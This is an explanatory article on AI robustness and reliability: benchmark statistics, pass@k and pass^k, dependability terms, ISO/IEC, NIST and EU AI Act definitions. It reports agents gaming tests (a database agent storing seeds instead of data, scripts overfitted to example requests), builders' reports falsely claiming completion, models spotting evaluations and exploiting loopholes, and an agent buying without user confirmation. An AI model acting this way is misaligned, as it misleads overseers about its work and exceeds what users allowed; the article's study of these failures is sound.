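# Robustness and reliability as goals for AI systems beyond benchmark accuracy

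## Why is a high benchmark score not enough?

Engineers want AI systems to be robust and reliable as well as to score highly on tests. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when conditions change. Reliability is whether it does what its users need every time they use it. AI developers have mostly compared their systems by benchmark accuracy, which is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that a system gets right, usually from one run per task. Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure robustness or reliability, so engineers need to decide how to define, measure and improve them, and whether they are one goal or two.

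In its narrow engineering sense, "reliability" means the probability that a system performs as required, without failure, for a stated period under stated conditions. Many AI researchers use the word more broadly to cover several properties, usually including robustness.

### How a benchmark works

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by hand. For a program that reads handwritten digits, the training data are thousands of small images, each labelled with the right digit. To check whether the program has learned to read digits or has only memorised the examples, its developers test it on a separate set of images that they kept out of training, called the test set, and count how many it gets right. A benchmark combines the training data and test set with a public ranking of competing systems. Freiesleben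 and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace this practice to the late 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA wanted to know whether the researchers it funded were making progress. Benchmarking has worked well enough that some benchmarks now leave little room for improvement. On MNIST, the classic set of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy.

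Freiesleben and Zezulka also set out what such a score allows one to conclude. Let f be the system, and let the test set hold n cases, each an input xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ. A loss function ℓ marks every answer, here 0 for right and 1 for wrong. The error on the test set is the average mark,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and benchmark accuracy is 1 − R̂(f). What a user cares about is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over new cases from the same source. The first number is a good estimate of the second on three conditions. The test cases must be independent of the system, so nobody may train on them. They must be independent draws from one distribution, the same one that the new cases come from. And there must be enough of them: with 500 cases and a score of 95%, chance alone leaves a margin of roughly two percentage points either way.

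Everyday use is most likely to violate the condition that test cases and real cases come from a common source. A digit reader that scored well on neatly completed forms may have to read envelopes that have been out in the rain. The problem is worse for a language model, which developers first train to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and then to answer questions and follow instructions. People ask it about tax letters, rashes and homework, and no test author has a list of those requests from which to draw a fair sample. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in several steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings, so a fair sample would also have to cover the states those surroundings can be in. Being tested can itself become a condition that sets the test apart from real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*,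 write that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

Competition also makes the first condition harder to meet. The usual objection to benchmarks is Goodhart's law, which says that a statistic becomes a worse measure once people compete over it. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, presents this objection alongside the successes of benchmarking.

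### What one average leaves out

Even if all three conditions hold, the score is a sound estimate only of an average, and any average leaves out much that matters to a user.

A benchmark score does not show how a system's errors are distributed. A telephone service that transcribes 95% of calls correctly could fail nearly everyone with one regional accent, and it would get the same score if its mistakes fell evenly on all callers. The score also does not show whether the service always garbles the same few sentences or occasionally garbles any sentence. Intermittent errors are common with language models because developers usually have them pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

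Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a test that exposes both problems. Its 544 questions are easy for people (one asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them) and come in families of four close variants. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each question, then calculated the chance that a model would get all sixteen answers right if it answered each of the four variants four times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the sixteen-answer measure. In every family, each of the five could get at least one of the sixteen right, so lack of ability does not explain the difference.

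The two figures together also show that the models' mistakes cluster on particular questions. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all sixteen would be right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶), but the models did much better than that. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers, across all the models, to visual perception, on a test where 58% of the questions include an image. The scores don't measure failure rates in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately kept questions that at least one model had already got wrong. A person working alone also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right.

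A model that does well when tested alone can do worse when members of the public use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to three language models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone. Then 1,298 members of the British public worked on the same scenarios, some with one of the models and others with whatever they would normally use at home. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations. Participants who used them named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, a lower rate than in the group without the models. Part of the loss happened at the start, as 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely opened with a message that left out information the model needed. Small differences in wording also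 mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

The models in that study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old now, and newer ones may well get more information from a worried patient. But the researchers also gave the models exam questions on the same conditions, to check whether ordinary testing would have predicted the problem. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

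A high accuracy score also doesn't show whether anyone could predict a system's failures. A satnav that loses its signal is more dangerous if it keeps giving directions than if it shows a warning. Two assistants may each get one invoice in twenty wrong, but if one of them flags the doubtful invoices, a clerk can check those and trust the rest. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare a single benchmark run to testing a car once in perfect weather. Their tests of agents found that reliability in the broad sense was improving more slowly than accuracy.

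A benchmark score does not measure how much harm a failure does, because the loss function above gives every wrong answer a 1. If one scheduling assistant books a meeting half an hour late and another deletes the calendar, each is marked as having made one error. Freiesleben and Zezulka make a similar point about weather models. A government that picks a forecasting system by its benchmark rank needs some assurance that the score reflects the consequences of the decisions it will base on those forecasts, and a missed storm does more harm than a missed shower.

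### The database that stopped storing data

In all these examples, someone at least knew what a right answer looked like. In a recent case from the University of California, Berkeley, a system passed every check but failed at the task it was built for.

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write key-value stores from scratch. A key-value store is about the simplest kind of database. A client stores a value under a key and later uses the key to retrieve it. The researchers chose it partly because correctness is easy to check. A read must return exactly the bytes last written, and they thought this left an agent no way to cheat. In each round of their pipeline, one agent proposes a design, another writes the code, the pipeline tests the program for correctness and speed, and a critic turns the results into advice for the next round.

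After about twelve rounds without progress, the program's speed rose roughly sixfold. A surprised human reviewer checked the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads data. The test values came from YCSB, a standard database workload that computes each value by a fixed rule from the key and a small seed. The agent exploited this by storing only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputing the value whenever a client requested it, so the entire workload fitted in memory. The program returned the correct values, but it would have been useless with real data such as customer addresses, which no rule can regenerate.

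*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws two ideas from the episode. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Here, nobody had written that a store must keep whatever values its clients supply, because it seemed too obvious. The model gap is the difference between the conditions the tests assume and the conditions of actual use. ("Model" here means a picture of the environment, not a language model.) The tests assumed predictable values, but real clients send arbitrary ones. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates the model gap with a medical device meant for patients, which trained nurses alone cannot adequately test.

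Krentsel and colleagues argue that closing one gap need not close the other. Making the test values less predictable would not add the missing sentence to the requirements, and adding that sentence would not make the test values more realistic. This is logically right, but in this case unpredictable values would have been enough to catch the shortcut, and Liu and colleagues recommend them as part of the repair. The requirement would still have been missing, which would have left room for other shortcuts.

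Better checking can solve only part of the problem. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish an evaluation gap, where tests accept a program that breaks the written requirements under the assumed conditions. A sound mathematical proof can close that gap, but it cannot show that the requirements match what people want or that the assumed conditions match the world. The researchers hold that nobody can certify either in open and changing settings. They allow exceptions for small, bounded problems, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where an engineer can write down the whole requirement and list every possible input.

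A second shortcut from the same project is harder to judge. The agent sped up its store on a recording of real traffic from Meta by using the keys themselves as storage positions. This worked because the keys in that recording were closely packed whole numbers. Text keys would have collided, and the store would have returned wrong data without warning. Liu and colleagues count this as a hack, but say it becomes legitimate specialisation if the owner intends to use only keys like those in the recording. Whether the design is a failure therefore depends on its operating conditions, which someone has to state.

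Other AI-optimised programs have had hidden faults like those from the Berkeley pipeline. *AIChilles* (2026) describes a tool that looks for workloads on which an AI-optimised program does worse than the program it replaced. The tool found 49 distinct weaknesses across five applications. When the researchers penalised such weaknesses during optimisation, the final programs avoided them but lost some of the original speed gain.

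### From 90 on the examples to 9.9 on the rest

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between passing the visible tests and doing the job over many attempts. The benchmark has 25 tasks in which one AI agent, the builder, has to make or improve another. In the ten Creation tasks, the builder starts from scratch with a written requirement, for instance for an agent that translates scientific PDFs, and two example cases. It can submit up to ten drafts, and each time it gets a score and comments on the examples. The researchers then freeze the result and run it on six cases that the builder has never seen, which cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out.

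In 50 runs, with five builders each attempting ten tasks, a high score on the examples did not indicate a better agent. In 11 of the runs, the builder finished with 90 or more out of 100 on the examples, and the resulting agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. The average over all 50 runs was 11.2, so the other 39 averaged about 11.6.

An AI system can score highly on example tasks and still fail on new ones. Asked for an agent that analyses databases, the model Qwen3.6 wrote a 2,073-line script that looked for phrases from the two example requests and ran prewritten queries for each. The script's score on the examples rose from 38 to 99 and ended at 96. On the unseen cases, it stopped five times within a hundredth of a second because it did not recognise the request, and the sixth time it looked for a table that did not exist.

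The example scores in the Creation tasks fail all three conditions for a trustworthy score, because the builder tuned its work on the examples, the unseen cases covered different conditions, and two cases are far too few. Changed conditions therefore can't fairly be blamed for the whole drop. The benchmark's five Optimization tasks help separate the causes. In these tasks, the builder improves a working agent, and the visible and unseen cases come from the same pool, with 10 to 50 visible cases per task. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but 1.8 on the unseen ones, so most of the gain disappeared even though the source of the cases had not changed.

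The size of the gap depends on the set-up. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt all ten Creation tasks with a different builder, more time per case and a slightly altered requirement, the average scores were 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the unseen cases. An AI model marked the Creation tasks, and the main comparison has only one run for each builder and task, although scores can vary widely between runs. When the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat a task from another part of the benchmark three times under fixed conditions, the results scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

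The builders' reports were of limited help in deciding whether to accept the work. Wang and colleagues compared 42 final reports from the Creation runs with records of what the builders had done. In six cases, the report said the work was complete but the records contradicted this. They found no such contradiction in the 19 reports of partial completion or failure.

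## How do engineers, standards and laws define robustness and reliability?

Reliability engineers estimate how often equipment will break down, and they use "reliability" narrowly, to mean a probability. Standards bodies, lawmakers and AI researchers have since adopted the word, along with "robustness", and they disagree about which term includes the other.

### Reliability as a probability

Let T be the time at which a system first fails. Its reliability at time t is the probability that no failure has happened by then:

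R(t) = P(T > t)

This starts at 1 and falls as time passes. The simplest case is a constant failure rate λ, which means that a system that has run for a year is no likelier to fail in the next hour than one that started this morning. To find R(t), divide the period into n short slices. The system fails in any one slice with a probability of about λt/n, so it survives all of them with a probability of about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

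R(t) = exp(−λt)

Suppose an assistant that files invoices fails once every 500 hours on average, so that λ is 0.002 per hour. Its chance of getting through a 40-hour week without a failure is exp(−0.08), or 92%. Its chance of getting through 500 hours is exp(−1), or 37%, so it will more likely than not fail before it reaches the average.

Software doesn't wear out as a bearing does. It fails when somebody's request reaches a mistake in it, so its failure rate depends on what people ask of it. Engineers therefore need an operational profile, which is a description of how often each kind of demand and condition occurs in actual use. If requests of kind i make up a share pᵢ of the total and fail with probability qᵢ, the chance that any one request fails is

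q = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Suppose the assistant fails on 0.1% of printed invoices and 5% of handwritten ones. If one invoice in ten is handwritten, it fails on 0.59% overall. If a new customer raises the handwritten share to half, it fails on 2.55%, more than four times as often, even though the program hasn't changed.

Statisticians have several models of how failure rates change as developers repair a system. ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), an outline for a proposed standard, lists some of these models and describes a study that applied them to self-driving test cars. The researchers counted a failure whenever the car gave a warning or the test driver had to take over. The Gompertz model fitted the records from Waymo and Cruise, but those from Pony AI and Zoox each needed a different model.

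The outline also describes a banking program that had been tested extensively, though nobody had measured its reliability. Its chance of running for one hour without failure turned out to be 10⁻⁸. Its makers modelled what an 85% chance of running for 24 hours would require, and learned of 45 more potential failures, which they then found and fixed. These figures are hard to reconcile. At a constant failure rate, the target allows about one failure every 148 hours, while the starting figure implies one about every three minutes, which is hard to believe of a program that had passed its tests. If 10⁻⁸ was actually the chance of failing, the program had already met the target. The example shows how engineers use the method, but these inconsistencies make it weak evidence that the method works.

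### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers must decide what counts as a failure before they can do any of this arithmetic. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the terms, based on discussions among computer engineers that began in 1980. A failure is an event in which "the delivered service deviates from correct service". An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant until an input activates them, and many errors never affect the service users receive.

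In the Berkeley database that kept seeds instead of data, the fault was the code that recomputed each value from its seed. It lay dormant during the tests because recomputing happened to give the right answer for every test value. If a client had stored a customer's address, the fault would have caused an error, because the database would have held a seed instead of the address. The failure would have come later, when the client requested the address and got something else. The scheme also covers the missing requirement, because Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

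Failures spread from one component to the next, because the failure of one is an external fault for any other that depends on it. One example in ISO/IEC's outline, from current practice, is a company that builds a product on a language model rented from a supplier. The supplier replaces the model with a better one, but the new model doesn't format its answers as the company's software requires, and the product stops working. The outline treats this as a reliability problem of the product, even though the model has improved.

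Avižienis and colleagues use "dependability" as the umbrella term. They define it first as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted", and then, to give engineers a criterion, as the ability to avoid failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". (Elsewhere in the paper the "and" is an "or", which makes the criterion stricter, since a system that fails mildly but constantly would then not be dependable.) Dependability has five main attributes:

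- availability, "readiness for correct service"
- reliability, "continuity of correct service"
- safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings
- integrity, the absence of improper alterations to the system
- maintainability, the ability to undergo changes and repairs.

Availability and reliability are easy to confuse, but a system can have high availability and low reliability. A server that crashes once an hour on average and restarts within a second is available 99.97% of the time. Its chance of running for eight hours without a crash is exp(−8), about one in 3,000. These crashes hardly matter to someone reading a news site hosted on the server, but they make it unsuitable for any job that has to run all day without interruption.

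The definition of reliability as continuity includes no number. Avižienis and colleagues connect it to R(t) by saying that engineers should understand every attribute in a "relative, probabilistic, sense", because faults are unavoidable and no system is totally reliable or safe.

Robustness is a secondary attribute, separate from the five, and is defined as "dependability with respect to external faults". External faults include attacks, which the paper describes as malicious external faults. Whether a fault counts as external depends heavily on where engineers draw the boundary of the system. In the example of the rented language model, the badly formatted answer is an external fault for the company's own software, so handling it takes robustness. For the whole product, model included, the same answer is an internal fault. Even a clearly external fault can do harm only if the system has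 an internal vulnerability that lets it in.

### Robustness inside reliability, and beside it

ISO/IEC 25059, the international standard on the quality of AI systems, makes robustness a part of reliability. It adapts ISO/IEC 25010, a general list of software qualities. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page from a software architecture project, the general list defines reliability as the degree to which a system "performs specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period of time". This is the narrow sense of reliability without the probability. ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2022), a draft of the first edition of ISO/IEC 25059, calls robustness "a new sub-characteristic of reliability" and defines it as how far a system can maintain "its level of performance under any circumstances". A companion standard on neural networks from ISO/IEC (2023) confirms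 that the published edition also places robustness under reliability.

Taken literally, these definitions make robustness broader than reliability, even though it is supposed to be a part of reliability, because reliability concerns specified conditions and robustness concerns any circumstances. The 2022 draft adds to the confusion by listing, among those circumstances, "harsh environmental conditions encompassing generalization, resilience, reliability".

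The committee is revising the standard but has kept robustness under reliability. CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), the European standards body's copy of the draft second edition, lists it there with faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. The draft defines robustness as the degree to which a system can "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances", where functional correctness means giving correct results with the precision needed. Robustness isn't in the draft's list of main changes. Voting on the draft closed on 12 March 2026, and by September arc42 listed the revision as a final draft.

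No AI system performs equally well under all circumstances, so testers need a more specific definition of robustness. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft standard on statistical testing, requires developers to specify at the outset which perturbations (changes to the input or its surroundings) the system should withstand. It also distinguishes robustness within the system's domain, the range of inputs its developers intend it to handle, from out-of-distribution robustness. For a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, in-domain robustness covers a cheap microphone, people talking in the background, or an English technical term that has become part of German, while out-of-distribution robustness covers a speaker from Austria.

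The draft also counts a change in proportions as out-of-distribution. If the developers expected equal numbers of men and women but 80% of the speakers are men, the system may perform differently even though every voice is of an expected kind. The handwritten invoices are an example of the same problem. Engineers calculate reliability in the narrow sense for a fixed operational profile, and this draft treats a change in that profile as a question of robustness.

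The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its framework for managing AI risk, and treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the others. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) discusses accuracy and robustness under this characteristic and takes its definitions from an ISO/IEC technical specification. Reliability is an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Robustness, which NIST also calls "generalizability", is a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Accuracy is the closeness of results to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". NIST warns that accuracy and robustness can be in tension with each other.

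NIST describes reliability as correct operation under the conditions of expected use, and robustness as extending to uses that nobody anticipated at first. A robust system should also limit the harm it may do to people in an unexpected setting, which overlaps slightly with what other schemes call safety. NIST covers attacks under a separate heading, "secure and resilient", which includes stolen models, poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a system go wrong. Resilience is the ability to return to normal after an unexpected adverse event, and security includes resilience as well as avoiding attacks and protecting against them. These descriptions come from version 1.0 of the framework, which NIST is revising.

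Even ISO/IEC documents use "reliability" in different senses. The international standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, defines it as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", without mentioning a time period or conditions. ISO/IEC's 2024 outline quotes that definition but bases its method on the narrow sense, failure-free operation for a specified period. It also excludes robustness from reliability assessment, although it cites ISO/IEC 25059, which treats robustness as part of reliability.

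### Robustness in European law

European policymakers first treated reliability as part of robustness. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines that included reliability in a section called "technical robustness and safety". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) quotes the guidelines as saying that technically robust systems "reliably behave as intended", minimize accidental harm and prevent unacceptable harm. The section also covers resistance to attack. The Commission kept attacks together with robustness in a 2020 policy paper, then moved them to a separate cybersecurity category in its first draft of the AI Act.

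The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, keeps that division. Its *Article 15* covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide university admissions or assess creditworthiness. These systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The article doesn't mention reliability. The closest requirement is consistent performance, which covers a period of time but doesn't specify a probability.

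The Act doesn't define robustness either, so lawyers have to work out its meaning from what the article requires. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", whether in the system or its environment, and providers may achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. Attempts by outsiders to exploit a system's weaknesses come under cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues conclude that robustness deals with accidental causes and cybersecurity with deliberate ones. Robustness in the Act is wider than in the definition Avižienis and colleagues gave because it includes faults inside the system, but narrower because it excludes attacks.

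Distinguishing robustness from cybersecurity by intention is awkward for engineers, because the same misreading of a scanned loan application could be a robustness problem if a coffee stain caused it and a cybersecurity problem if a fraudster's mark did. Nolte and colleagues point out that an earlier EU law, the Cybersecurity Act, counts both accidental and deliberate threats as cybersecurity. They also note that the AI Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attacks, and they suggest that lawmakers set a higher standard for accidents because providers have more control over them. Another difficulty is that the AI Act regulates whole systems, including their sensors, databases and user interfaces, whereas most technical research on robustness is about the model alone.

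The meaning of "consistently" is also unsettled. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading it as low variance over time, so that a system's accuracy or robustness stays near its usual level. This differs from getting the same result each time the same task is run under the same conditions. A chatbot that answered 95% of questions correctly every month would be consistent in Nolte and colleagues' sense, even if the questions it got wrong changed from day to day.

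Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, applies it from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys, it applies from 2 August 2028. One reason the lawmakers give for these dates is that the technical standards are late. Nolte and colleagues hope those standards will specify how to measure robustness and consistent performance.

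### A four-part definition for AI agents

Researchers at Princeton University have proposed a definition of reliability in the broad sense for AI agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) surveyed how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing judge reliability, and found four recurring concerns.

Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way each time it runs under identical conditions. American aviation rules, for example, require flight-critical software to execute deterministically. Robustness is whether a system "degrades gracefully or fails abruptly" when conditions depart from normal, which is why regulators require aircraft sensors to be tested in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. Predictability is whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. Safety is how severe the consequences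 are when it fails. Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The formula for R(t) gives an aircraft at exactly that rate about a one in 10,000 chance of such a failure in 100,000 flight hours.

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" only for the harm an agent does when it fails at a legitimate task, and they leave deliberate attacks out of their tests. Their definition of reliability includes safety, but they exclude it from their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

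The schemes differ in which term contains which:

| Scheme | Place of reliability | Place of robustness | Place of deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | One of five main attributes of dependability | A secondary attribute of dependability, for external faults | Within robustness |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | A main quality characteristic | Part of reliability | Adversarial inputs within robustness (2022 draft); security is a separate characteristic |
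| NIST | Part of "valid and reliable" | Beside reliability, under the same heading | Under "secure and resilient" |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Part of "technical robustness and safety" | In the name of the umbrella | Part of "technical robustness and safety" |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not mentioned | Beside accuracy and cybersecurity | Under cybersecurity |
| Rabanser and colleagues | The umbrella | One of four parts of reliability | Outside the tests |

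Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons why the classical definition doesn't transfer directly to agents. One is that it needs a clear idea of failure, which is ambiguous for agents. An agent may reach the right outcome in an unsafe way, or produce something that looks acceptable but breaks an unwritten rule. They mention an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation, which could count as a failure even if the right goods arrived.

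Their next reason is that the operational profile is open-ended. An agent can encounter any web page, tool or instruction, and no designer has listed them in advance. In the invoice formula, nobody knows the shares pᵢ, or even how many kinds of request there are, so nobody can calculate the sum.

They also argue that no one has specified the operating conditions. Agents behave partly at random, and the range of conditions in which they work well shifts as the software, data and users around them change. Engineers can handle the randomness, because the classical definition of reliability is a probability and they routinely apply it to parts that fail at random. The shifting range is harder to handle, since a measured failure rate may be wrong within months.

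These obstacles are serious for a general-purpose agent but smaller for one with a narrow job. The researchers who studied self-driving cars counted disengagements as failures. Similarly, ISO/IEC's outline proposes counting a scheduling assistant's overlapping or otherwise incorrect meetings as failures and fitting a model to them. For the product built on a rented language model, it suggests measuring how often the supplier's updates break the product, which treats a change in conditions as another event to count. One of the benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues use similarly gives agents a fixed set of customer-service tasks in a simulated environment and counts a success only when the final database matches the expected one. An engineer could calculate a classical failure probability on this benchmark, but would have no good reason to expect it to hold for real customers.

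Rabanser and colleagues therefore call their scheme a "working operationalization", a set of things researchers can measure now, and say they are not redefining reliability. They accept the classical definition as the eventual aim and expect measurement and formal theory to develop in parallel. They argue that software engineering developed this way too, since engineers counted defects and estimated failure rates before they had mature models of how reliability grows.

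They also concede that "reliability", their umbrella term, overlaps substantially with dependability. They leave out availability and maintainability, which in their view depend more on the computers and software that serve a model than on how the agent behaves. They keep the word "reliability" because safety standards use it for the behaviour they study, and because "dependability" would draw attention to the attributes they exclude. Readers who learned the word from Avižienis and colleagues, who list safety and reliability as separate attributes, won't expect reliability to include safety.

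The match with the classical term is also loose. Rabanser and colleagues relate consistency and robustness to continuity of correct service, but they designed their measures to be independent of how capable an agent is. An assistant that got every invoice wrong in the same way would be perfectly consistent but have zero reliability in the narrow sense. A buyer can use the four-part scheme to compare two agents on the same tests, provided that they also compare the agents' accuracy. The scheme doesn't yield a failure rate, so the buyer couldn't calculate either agent's chance of working a 40-hour week without failing.

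## How is success on repeated attempts measured and improved?

The most direct way to measure how often an AI system fails is to give it the same task several times and count the failures. Testers can use that count to estimate pass@k ("pass at k"), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. Researchers already used pass@k for models that write code, since a programmer can test several candidate programs and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs like customer service, where every customer with the same problem should get the same correct treatment.

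### Two measures from the same runs

If a system succeeds at a task with probability p on every attempt, independently of its other attempts, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Testers don't know p. They run the task n times, count c successes, and estimate both measures from those two numbers. Simply using c/n in place of p makes pass^k look too good. Take a task with p = 0.5, so that pass^2 is 0.25, and run it twice. The observed success rate will be 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, and its square averages 0.375. Yao and colleagues avoid this error by looking at every possible choice of k runs out of the n. If C(n, k) is the number of such choices, the estimates for one task are

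pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks. With five successes in six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four runs, and five of these contain no failure. Pass^4 is therefore 1/3 and pass@4 is 1.

Two systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly on these measures. Suppose systems A and B both score 80% on the same ten tasks. A always solves eight of them and never solves the other two, while B solves each of the ten 80% of the time. Over five attempts, pass^5 is 0.80 for A but about 0.33 for B (0.8⁵). Pass@5 is 0.80 for A but over 0.999 for B (1 − 0.2⁵).

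A is better for repeated, unattended work, such as processing refunds, if its owner finds out which two tasks it can't do and gives those to a person. B is better where someone can easily recognise a right answer and ask again after a wrong one, as a programmer with good tests can. Researchers at Princeton make a similar distinction in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, where they accept moderate reliability in a coding assistant whose work people review, but not in an agent that changes a database by itself.

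If five requests arrive at random from a large pool with the same mix of tasks, A and B each have a 33% chance of getting all five right. Pass^k does not measure this chance of getting through a day of varied work.

### What repeated tests have found

τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. An AI agent plays the customer-service worker, with a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing the company's database. A second language model plays the customer, who may want to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed for the cheapest version. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the one correct state and its replies contain the information the customer needed.

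In 2024 the best model on the shop tasks, GPT-4o, solved 61% of them on a single try, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance of solving every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved a group of tasks nearly every time, as A does. The simulated customer also worded its requests differently from one run to the next, so pass^8 on τ-bench partly measures robustness to wording.

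Newer agents still give inconsistent results across repeated attempts. *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools in realistic product settings, reports that Kimi-K3 had a pass@3 of 87.6% and a pass^3 of 58.8%, while GPT-5.5 had 83.0% and 57.6%. Requiring every attempt to succeed can also reveal differences between systems that otherwise score similarly. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) notes that scores on another test, APIFlow-Bench, span 7 points if the best of five runs counts and 44 points if all five must succeed.

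Wrong answer keys are especially damaging in tests of repeated attempts, because a system that is always right will fail the affected question every time. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in fifteen benchmarks that developers had largely stopped using because models scored so well on them. They had several models answer 3,662 questions and read every question on which at least one model disagreed with the key. They removed 662 questions as badly written (one said a farm had ten cattle stalls, then said it had twenty) and corrected the key for others. On most of the benchmarks, faults in the benchmark caused more than half of the models' apparent failures.

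On most of the cleaned benchmarks, every model still made real mistakes. When told that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", several leading models of January 2025 answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. When asked which of two events came second, some models named the first more than 85% of the time. Vendrow and colleagues call a model reliable on a kind of question if it is always or nearly always right, which is closer to near-perfect accuracy than to consistency. Their cleaning method would miss any question on which every model agreed with a wrong answer key.

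In *Humanity's First Exam*, the score on which the best models averaged 86% combines consistency with robustness, because it requires success on every repeat of all four variants in a family. Kelly and colleagues also report intermediate scores, which let readers separate the two. The table gives percentages for a few of the models.

| Model and reasoning effort | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right four times in four | Right on all sixteen tries in a family |
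|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9 | 97.9 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The five best models averaged 96.9% on one try and only slightly less, 95.5%, when all four attempts at a question had to be right. Their average fell by almost ten more points when they had to succeed on all four variants.

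Most of that ten-point drop comes from asking four questions instead of one, so it doesn't measure lost robustness. If a model had a 95.5% chance of answering a question correctly all four times, it would do so for four unrelated questions about 83% of the time (0.955⁴), which is slightly worse than the models' actual result. The variants were also about as hard as the original questions, so rewording did not lower performance on average.

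The variants are more useful for showing how narrow the failures are. In 61% to 85% of the families where they had any failure, the twelve best models failed on only one of the four variants and got the other three right on all six runs.

### Why long tasks fail more often

A long task is a chain of steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the work would take a human. This is the constant failure rate of the engineers' R(t), with human working time in place of hours of operation. If T₅₀ is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

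S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The length of task that it completes with probability p is

Tₚ = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5

which makes the 80% length about a third of the 50% length, the 90% length about a seventh and the 99% length about one seventieth.

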